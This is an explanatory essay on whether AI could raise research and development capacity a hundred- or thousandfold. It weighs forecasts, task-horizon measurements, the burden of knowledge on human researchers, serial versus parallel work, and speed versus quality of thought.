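# Whether AI Could Multiply Research and Development Capacity by Orders of Magnitude

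## The claim and the terms it needs

Research and development (R&D) is the work of discovering new things and turning them into products, treatments and methods. The amount of R&D the world can do has so far depended on the number of trained people, which grows slowly. Artificial intelligence (AI) could loosen this limit, because a company that has trained one capable system can run many copies of it, keep them working day and night, and make them faster with better hardware. Some forecasters and the heads of several AI companies therefore expect AI to multiply the world's research capacity by a hundred, a thousand or more. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree widely about whether knowledge and technology would then advance a hundred or a thousand times as fast.

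### What the proponents expect

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay describes a "powerful AI" that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it could run millions of instances, each working at "roughly 10x-100x human speed". Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10. The speed figure is based on how fast AI systems at the time could read a page (a couple of seconds) and write one (about 20 seconds), and does not measure how long a system needs to solve a hard problem.

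Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and put a number on the population: 50 million geniuses, who take ten cognitive actions for every one that other people take. (The same sentence has AI systems running hundreds of times faster than humans, so the ten is evidently a round figure.)

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a related case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They write that AI researchers could "focus on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes", or spend the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. They think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not.

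An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two are a factor of a hundred and three a factor of a thousand. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in the programs that use it, grows by about one order of magnitude a year. Each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same machines. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to run 10 billion AI instances for each one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI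 work to about a quarter each year, and a job that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Genewein and colleagues caution that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, in which case the number of copies would grow more slowly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse count roughly ten million working researchers worldwide. One million AI copies working at ten times human speed would match their output. Amodei's 50 million copies, at the same speed, would do the work of 500 million people, or fifty times the present research workforce, without counting any advantage in intelligence. Yet Amodei predicts that biology would speed up about tenfold, and he is "very skeptical" that a century of biological progress could fit into a single year.

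### Capacity, output and the rate of progress

Predictions about AI and science often sound alike but concern different quantities. *AI in Science*, a review of the economics by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), quotes Amodei and two other heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects that by 2035 anyone should be able to call on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hopes to cut the time it takes to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. Altman is talking about how much intellectual capacity would be available, Hassabis about how long it takes to design one drug, and Amodei about how fast a whole field moves.

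*Research capacity* is the amount of research that can be done in a year, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort similarly, by the number of remote human researchers who could make an equal contribution. *Research output* is what the work produces, such as papers, code and candidate drugs. The *rate of progress* is how quickly research achieves its aims, such as finding proofs, getting drugs approved or reducing the cost of computing. A *speed-up* is the rate of progress with AI divided by what the rate would have been without it, so a speed-up of 10 is one order of magnitude.

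Research output can far exceed research progress. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in one batch, after giving an unreleased model simple prompts on about 4,000 open problems. Peter Woit of Columbia University complained in a blog post, *Slopocalypse*, that the collection was a disorganised mess and that some of the proofs were wrong. His larger objection was that mathematicians reward solving problems only as a proxy for the new understanding they want. Counting papers would overstate what OpenAI achieved. Counting correct proofs would be fairer, though it would not satisfy Woit. Measuring progress therefore requires first deciding which outcome to count.

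Progress can fall even further behind capacity. In a hypothetical laboratory, one researcher needs 100 days for a study: 50 days at a desk, reading, designing and analysing, and 50 days waiting for cell cultures to grow. If 30 AI copies replace the researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast, research capacity rises 900-fold. Each copy finishes the desk work in about 1.7 days, but the cells still need 50, so a study takes 51.7 days. If the laboratory buys 30 sets of equipment, the copies finish 30 studies in that time, or about 58 every 100 days, a 58-fold rise in output.

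But if each study has to start from the result of the one before, the copies cannot work on successive studies at the same time, and the series proceeds 100/51.7, or about 1.9, times as fast as before. Putting all 30 copies on the desk work of a single study hardly helps. Even if they divide it perfectly and finish in 80 minutes, the cells still take 50 days, so the speed-up stays just under 2.

Progress could have kept pace with output if the 30 studies had been independent of each other and equally useful, but output would have risen no more than twofold if the laboratory had owned only one set of equipment. Both figures of 30 come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), in which five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make progress in their own field 2 to 20 times as fast.

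As one of those five pointed out, counting capacity in human researchers also has a weakness, because AI systems are very unlikely to resemble people in everything except speed. They will be much better at some things and worse at others, so no single rate can convert their work into human work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an extreme case. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would in some ways have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. That figure is enormous, but it covers only one task in biology.

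### Research as a set of tasks

A research project consists of several tasks: choosing a question, reading what others have found, designing a study, carrying out the experiment, analysing the results and checking whether they hold. Agrawal and colleagues group the middle of the process into four stages, which they call question generation, idea generation, design generation and testing, and they write the growth of knowledge as

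Ȧ = ω · A · S, with ω = α · β · γ · δ.

Here Ȧ is the new knowledge gained in a given time, A the knowledge that already exists, S the number of scientists and ω their productivity. The four Greek letters on the right stand, loosely, for productivity at each of the four stages. Because they multiply, a tenfold gain at any one stage raises the product tenfold, and a very low value at any one stage greatly reduces it. In the invented laboratory, however, the days spent on each stage add up, so faster desk work can never save more days than the desk work took. A model that multiplies productivities therefore predicts much larger speed-ups from the same improvement in AI than a model that adds times.

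The tasks also differ in how long they take and how important they are. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI Researchers on Automation of AI R&D* reports that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but take up relatively little of a project, while coding and debugging take much more time, even for senior staff. These differences complicate the idea of an *automation share*, the fraction of research tasks that machines do instead of people. A system that took over all the coding and debugging would free most of a researcher's hours, but the person would still decide what to try next.

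*Serial speed* is how fast one mind or system gets through steps that must come in order. *Parallel copies* are systems working at the same time on different parts of a problem, or on different attempts at it. AI offers both, and recent work in mathematics used both. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, improved a long-standing partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model first explored 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subagents, helper copies that each worked on part of the job. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that OpenAI reportedly put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the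 equations of fluid flow.

Ten thousand agents can try ten thousand routes at once, but none of them can build on an intermediate result that nobody has proved yet. They also have to combine their findings, which human teams do slowly, through talk and text. Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to do this faster, because a company can copy a system with everything in its memory, and identical copies can directly share what they learn.

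As of December 2026, AI systems carry out many of these tasks, in some fields better than anyone. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs step by step, certified its 17 million lines within a day, although the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. Genewein and colleagues list other results: a proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. AI judgement is also improving. When researchers compared human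 and AI decisions about what to do next in AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the company's 2025 models, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). AI has achieved less in physics, where an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the word fragments in which such models read and write) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that physicists need experiments anyway to decide between theories that all work on paper.

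### How far opinions differ

Daron Acemoglu is the best-known doubter among economists. In 2024 he estimated that over ten years AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.55%, and gross domestic product by at most 0.90%. These figures are totals for the decade. He left out any effect of AI on the process of science because large advances of that sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". By contrast, the growth economist Charles Jones has explored a case in which AI takes over innovation and the economy grows by perhaps 10% a year, though as a thought experiment and not a forecast. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to Acemoglu treating AI as a replacement for labour in existing tasks, while Jones treats it as a source of new ideas.

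Two years into the decade Acemoglu's forecast covers, the way mathematics is done has already changed on a large scale, so his reason for leaving science out looks weaker. His estimates may still hold, since they concern the whole economy and a proof about prime numbers adds almost nothing to it. Agrawal and colleagues take a position between those of the two economists. They expect human judgement to remain indispensable in parts of science for about ten years, and they would call a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational. They also advise discounting predictions by the heads of AI companies, because optimism helps those companies raise money.

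Professional forecasters gave modest odds even to a speed-up well short of one order of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI research would soon achieve six years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in two years, a threefold speed-up. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

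Those answers date from August 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Unlike the forecasters, who predicted how fast the field would move, he predicted what a system could do. A system could meet his description even if its successor took months to train.

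Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the limit lies outside the machines. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra, he argues that products such as self-driving cars improve only by being used in real conditions and failing there. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Amodei partly agrees, noting that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and that many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one. He expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around such obstacles over the years, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with work on cells in a dish.

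## What limited attention and working life cost human research

Research is held back by outside constraints, such as slow-growing cells and cautious customers, and by the limits of researchers themselves. People take in information slowly, spend about 25 years growing up and studying, work perhaps 2,000 hours a year, and retire after a career of about 40 years. An AI system might have none of these limits, and studies of human scientists and inventors give some idea of how much research would gain as a result.

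### The burden of knowledge

Each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the growth economist Charles Jones) calls this the *burden of knowledge*. Newcomers can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, and specialists need colleagues who know the rest. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

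Jones tested the theory on 2.9 million US patents from 1963 to 1999. The 2.1 million from 1975 onwards name their inventors, so Jones could follow individuals from one patent to the next. Patents do not give dates of birth, so Jones used a program to look up 224,152 inventors on a public records website. It found a unique match for 56,281, about a quarter. The matched inventors were not a random sample of all inventors, but adjusting for the differences hardly changed the results on age.

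The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and it rose in each of 36 fields of technology. The age at first patent also rose, by 0.66 years per decade. Jones calculated this using only people whose first recorded patent came after 1985, when they were between 25 and 35, because older people might have had patents before the records began. This restriction probably understates the trend, since it excludes anyone who started after 35.

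Jones measured specialisation by calculating how often inventors who worked alone switched between 414 classes of technology from one patent to the next. The likelihood of switching fell by about 6% per decade. The decline appeared in 34 of the 36 fields but was statistically significant in only 20.

Fields differ in how much knowledge lies behind a new invention. Jones estimated this by counting the patents that a patent cites, the patents those cite in turn, and so on. Where the count was higher, teams were larger and lone inventors changed field less often. Yet the first patent came at an average age of about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields, in furniture as in nuclear technology. Jones explains the pattern with a model in which the cost of education is

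E = (b · D)^ε.

Here D is the depth of knowledge in a field, b is the breadth of it that a person chooses to learn, and ε is a positive number. If one field required much more education than another for the same income, newcomers would avoid it, so in the long run people spend about the same on education in every field. Because this spending, E, is fixed, b · D is fixed too, and someone who enters a field twice as deep can master only half the breadth. In the model, narrower inventors have fewer ideas, so the growth of knowledge tends to make each new inventor less productive. AI would change this calculation because a company pays to train a system once, and every copy starts with what it learned.

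Eminent researchers show the same delay. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their notable work rose by six years over the twentieth century. They did not make up for the later start by producing more after early middle age, so they had fewer productive years. If a career shrank from 46 years to 40, restoring the lost years would raise lifetime output by 15% at a constant rate of work.

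Having more to learn is only one possible reason that researchers train for longer. Westover (2026), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation*, lists others. As more people earn doctorates, employers may ask for further qualifications to tell candidates apart. American doctoral programmes take much longer than European ones in many fields, although both lead to the same frontier. Science also recruits from a far larger population than it did in 1900, which by itself could change the average age at discovery. These explanations weaken the evidence from researchers' ages that there is more to learn, but they do less to explain why lone inventors stay closer to one field, or why teams are larger where the knowledge is deeper.

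### What researchers lose by changing fields

Specialists can move to another field, but the further they move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Benjamin Jones and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), found this pattern by comparing millions of papers and patents with their authors' earlier work. The loss of impact has grown over the past five decades, as one would expect if newcomers have more and more to learn.

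*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of a version with an earlier title, praised the data but suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thought the study neglected the benefits of moving, and questioned its use of journals rather than fields for the analysis.

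Scientists who work across many fields throughout their careers make up a shrinking share of the profession. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues sorted 2.8 million scientists by their publications in 292 research fields. They defined generalists as scientists with less than half of their papers in any one field. The share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s.

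### The arithmetic of hours and careers

A system that works all 8,760 hours of the year puts in 4.4 times as many as a person who works 2,000. Someone who retires at 65 after a 40-year career has worked for 40 of those 65 years, so a worker who needed no childhood or education would gain at most a factor of 1.6. Together, the two give a factor of about 7.

Even the 1.6 is too high, because research capacity is measured by the researchers at work in a given year, and their past years at school do not reduce what they do now. Skipping education does not lengthen anyone's working day, though it saves the cost of raising and teaching the next generation and lets a workforce grow quickly.

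Many researchers spend part of their working hours teaching, applying for grants and managing other people. If half of the 2,000 hours goes into research, the combined factor doubles to about 14, and if a quarter does, it reaches about 28. Depending on that share, a thousandfold gain in capacity would still need a further factor of 35 to 140, which would have to come from copying, serial speed or quality of thought.

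The forecasts rely mainly on copying and speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse equate a million copies at ten times human speed with ten million researchers, but they leave out the longer hours AI can work. If "ten times" refers to the speed in each hour of work, running day and night would make the same copies equal to 44 million researchers.

OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, as one agent-day. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents' work at the company rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-days per researcher per day. One agent running round the clock supplies three agent-days, so 5.7 takes almost two agents that never stop, or a larger number that run part of the time. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were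 running at least four agents at once. Agents still fail at many of their tasks, so 5.7 agent-days are not equivalent to the work of 5.7 additional researchers.

### What no sum of careers can do

One long career may not be equivalent to several short ones, and five specialists in five fields may not be equivalent to one person who knows all five. Adding up hours ignores both possible differences.

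Risha and colleagues tested the second by comparing teams of only generalists with teams of only specialists from different fields. The generalist teams were 31% more likely to write a paper in the top 5% for disruption, a measure of how often later authors cite a paper without also citing the works it drew on. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for team size, year of publication and average career age. The study was observational, so talent or temperament may explain part of the result, and 31% is far from an order of magnitude. But human generalists know only a handful of fields, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of fields.

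The average scientist in the study publishes in four of the 292 fields. Those four fields form six pairs, out of 42,486 possible pairs among all 292. There are about 4.1 million combinations of three fields, and covering them all would take at least a million scientists with four fields each. A single mind that knew all 292 fields would cover every combination. Most combinations surely yield nothing useful, and someone still has to recognise the few worth pursuing. Even so, Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that bringing together wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage of AI. Jones points to GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that searches for new materials, as an early sign that AI can find combinations that would be hard or expensive for people to see.

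Research also loses time when a problem outlasts a career. Suppose a problem needs 200 years of thought and nobody can divide it into parts. Five careers of 40 years would not be enough, because each successor must first learn what the predecessor understood, including things the predecessor never wrote down. If this takes ten years, each successor has only 30 left, and the problem needs seven researchers. If it takes 40 years, no number of successors could solve it. A mind that could work on the problem for all 200 years would avoid these losses.

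Studies of human careers cannot show how common such problems are, because nobody has lived long enough to solve one. A longer working life could also have a drawback, since a mind that worked on a problem for two centuries might keep its early mistakes, whereas a newcomer would have started afresh.

### How far current AI escapes these limits

A current language model can draw on knowledge from far more fields than any person, but its attention and memory are also limited. It can take into account only a limited stretch of text at once, called its *context window*. On a long job the window fills up, and the software around the model has to shorten or drop earlier material. What a model learned in training normally stays fixed while people use it, so a new session starts with no memory of the last one unless the user or the software has kept notes.

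METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, measures something close to the ability to sustain a long piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the model usually takes less time. METR counts only work that people cannot easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row are still one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task, because each repair may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

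The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete half the time, called their time horizon, has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By May 2026 the best measured model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had reached about 16 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's horizon at only about four hours when the required success rate is 80%.

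All these figures are rough. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

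In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. More memory would not obviously fix these failures.

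Newsroom America gives the doubling time of METR's original chart as four months. At that pace, AI would go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours in seven doublings, or a little over two years. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Difficulty rose more evenly above half an hour, but a year is far beyond the range of those tasks.

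Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Running more copies helps with the remaining tasks, where the outcome varies, but does little for those that every copy fails.

Agents do worse on real work inside AI companies than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's benchmark to current models gives task lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure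 and 41 times the Google figure.

Familiarity with the work may explain much of this gap. METR timed skilled people who were new to each task, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast, so a task METR would rate at ten hours might take one hour inside a company. That would leave a factor of three or four, which unclear goals and dependence on other people's work could account for. The same factor of ten suggests how much an agent loses by starting every session without memory of the project. It has to rely on whatever notes fit in its context window, whereas people gain familiarity as they work.

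Models also have short working lives. When METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, it remeasured only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available to the public. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added estimates for five successive versions of GPT-5. Unlike a human researcher, a new model doesn't need years to grow up, and it can read its predecessor's notes, but anything the old model worked out but didn't write down is lost.

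Even so, a model can do a great deal of thinking in the short time it is in use. Running without pause for one year at ten times human speed, it would do the equivalent of 87,600 hours of human work. That is about 44 working years, slightly more than a full career. Centuries of work on one problem would require either a much higher speed or notes good enough for a long series of models to continue the work.

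## How thinking faster differs from thinking better

A digital mind could in principle run far more than ten times as fast as a person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That estimate is low if a year of work means a year of ordinary office hours, since eight hours at that speed contain eight million hours, or 4,000 working years.

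A teacup dropped from a height of one metre takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor. To a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a person's, the fall would seem to take 75 minutes, long enough to order a new cup and read a couple of papers. But if the new cup took a day to arrive, the wait would feel like 27 years.

Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises the two other forms he describes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. Bostrom thinks any one form could eventually create the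 other two, so all three could accomplish the same things in the end, but until then they suit different tasks.

### Speed and number

If a job has 1,000 steps that would each take a person a day, one mind running 1,000 times as fast as a person finishes it in a day, whether or not the steps depend on each other. A thousand people also finish in a day if the steps are independent, but if each step needs the result of the one before, only one person can work at a time and the job takes 1,000 days.

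According to the reading guide, a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it doesn't need to divide the work or spend time communicating. The guide's one counterexample is that a group's members differ in knowledge and approach. A fast mind could try different approaches in turn, but only if it can drop its first idea and think differently.

Using many agents can still achieve a great deal when the work divides easily. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked the company's Claude Fable 5.2 model to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which worked around the clock for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. If 1,000 of them ran the whole time, they worked a total of 192,000 hours, which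 would have taken a single agent at the same speed about 22 years. An operating system suits this approach because one agent can write the disk driver while another writes the login screen.

Computer scientists define this distinction exactly. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may need as much computation in total as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

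The formal definition uses circuits made of simple logic gates. A circuit's width is the number of gates that work at the same time, and its depth is the longest chain of gates in which each needs the previous one's output. For a problem of size N, Liu and colleagues call the problem parallel if some circuit can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of N, such as N³, and a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. They call every other problem *inherently serial*. If N is a million, log N (to base 2) is about 20, so a circuit of depth (log N)² would take about 400 successive steps, compared with a million for working through the input one item at a time. A wider circuit can sometimes shorten the chain for a serial problem too, but its width then grows exponentially and soon exceeds what engineers could build.

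In an online companion to the paper, Liu and colleagues give the example of balls bouncing in a box. A formula gives the position of a single ball after ten seconds. With five balls, each collision depends on earlier ones, so a computer has to work through them in order. The hypothesis is that many important problems for AI, including reasoning, decision making and simulating physical systems, are like the five balls, and that progress on them requires more serial as well as more parallel computation.

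The argument assumes that some problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time are hard to divide among processors. Nearly all specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The theory also concerns the hardest cases of a problem. A parallel method may still handle most of the cases that arise in practice or give a good enough approximation. Sometimes researchers can avoid the chain of steps by asking a different question. Predicting the position of every air molecule in a room requires following the collisions, but physicists can predict temperature and pressure directly. Scientists routinely make such substitutions, so the assumption doesn't settle how much of research is serial.

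Adding more thinkers is an even less certain substitute for better thinking. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, remarks that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but sees no clear connection between the number of individuals making a decision and the intelligence of the decision. One reader of the Bostrom guide argued that there may be thousands of times as many composers now as in the eighteenth century, with better training, but there are not thousands of Mozarts. Other readers answered that earlier generations had taken the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, whereas later ones required stacks of perfectly clean layers. The history of science fits both explanations, because the number of scientists and the difficulty of the remaining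 problems rose together.

### When speed can replace quality

Bostrom defines quality by what people cannot do "in practice", and some problems are beyond people only because they would take 10,000 years. A fast mind could solve those without having better ideas than people do. It could try one idea after another, as long as it could recognise a good one.

How much speed helps depends on how quickly the possibilities multiply. Suppose an answer consists of a series of yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. Ten choices give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If a mind that has time to test all of them becomes a thousand times as fast, it can test about a million in the same period, which is enough for 20 choices. A thousandfold speed-up therefore adds only ten choices, and a millionfold speed-up adds 20. With 100 choices there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to test at any plausible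 speed.

Games show the same range. Hutter points out that perfect play in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is easy to learn, so a faster player can only make the same moves sooner. In chess, a computer could in principle find perfect play by following every possible line to the end of the game, but that search is far too large to carry out. A faster machine gets closer to perfect play without reaching it.

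Good judgement shortens a search by avoiding most of the combinations. If a problem involves 50 choices, a researcher who makes each one correctly 80% of the time has a 0.8⁵⁰ chance of getting them all right, and so needs about 70,000 attempts on average. A researcher who is right 90% of the time needs about 194, so the first would have to work about 360 times faster to keep up. Speed can replace judgement much more easily in short problems than in long ones. With ten choices, the first researcher would have to be only about three times faster, but with 100 choices, about 130,000 times faster. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that nobody learns from a failure until the end, which makes the search harder than most research.

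All these searches end when the searcher finds the answer and recognises it. If good answers are hard to recognise, more speed produces more wrong answers along with the right ones. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is right, and a quick check passes every right idea and 1% of the wrong ones. From a thousand ideas, the check passes one right idea and about ten wrong ones. A mind a thousand times as fast produces a million ideas, and the check passes 1,000 right ones and about 10,000 wrong ones. About one in eleven of the ideas that pass is still right, but someone now has about 11,000 to sort instead of 11.

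If one idea in a thousand is right, a check that passed all the right ideas and only 0.1% of the wrong ones would leave a set in which about half were right. A fast mind might achieve this by spending its extra time on checking rather than on new ideas. Repeated checks catch careless slips, but not mistakes that the mind makes every time because it misunderstands something.

### Whether speed counts as intelligence

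Some definitions of intelligence include speed. The essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil defining intelligence as the best use of "limited resources—including time" to achieve goals. The AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum define it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution among an immense number of possibilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter leave out time and define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

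A related approach measures intelligence as success divided by the resources used. If two systems do equally well, the one that uses fewer resources counts as more intelligent. The result depends on which resources are counted. If a program runs ten times as fast because its owner bought ten times as many chips, it has become more intelligent per hour but not per chip. If it runs ten times as fast on the same chips, it has improved by both measures, even though it gives the same answers as before.

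Hutter asks whether a program is more intelligent if it only gives the same answers sooner, and considers what happens when a mind, its surroundings, or both speed up. If both speed up equally, nothing changes for the mind except that the world beyond them appears to slow down. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to what any mind can extract from so little information. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind receives more information for each decision but has less time to consider it.

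These cases suggest that faster thinking helps research most when the experiments speed up too. A faster computer speeds up both a mind's thinking and its simulations of molecules, but experiments on living cells take as long as before, so a mind studying cells gains only more time to choose the next experiment well.

Hutter thinks speed and intelligence are different but hard to separate cleanly, because many programs give better answers when they have more time. The clearest evidence of a difference comes from biology: "Humans are not faster but more intelligent than dogs." A dog with 10,000 times as long to think would presumably still not prove a theorem. Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit, at which minds could differ only in speed and information. Hutter doubts that people are already near that limit but cannot rule it out. If they are, AI could add almost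 nothing except faster thinking and more minds.

### The slow-corporations thought experiment

Few people have a reliable sense of what a research group 50 times as fast could achieve. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland suggest starting with the easier question of how much a much slower group would lose. They compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

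| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers run 50 times as fast as people, including a factor of three from working day and night. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times. To expect much less, one would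 have to explain why SlowCorp would do so badly or accept that it would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

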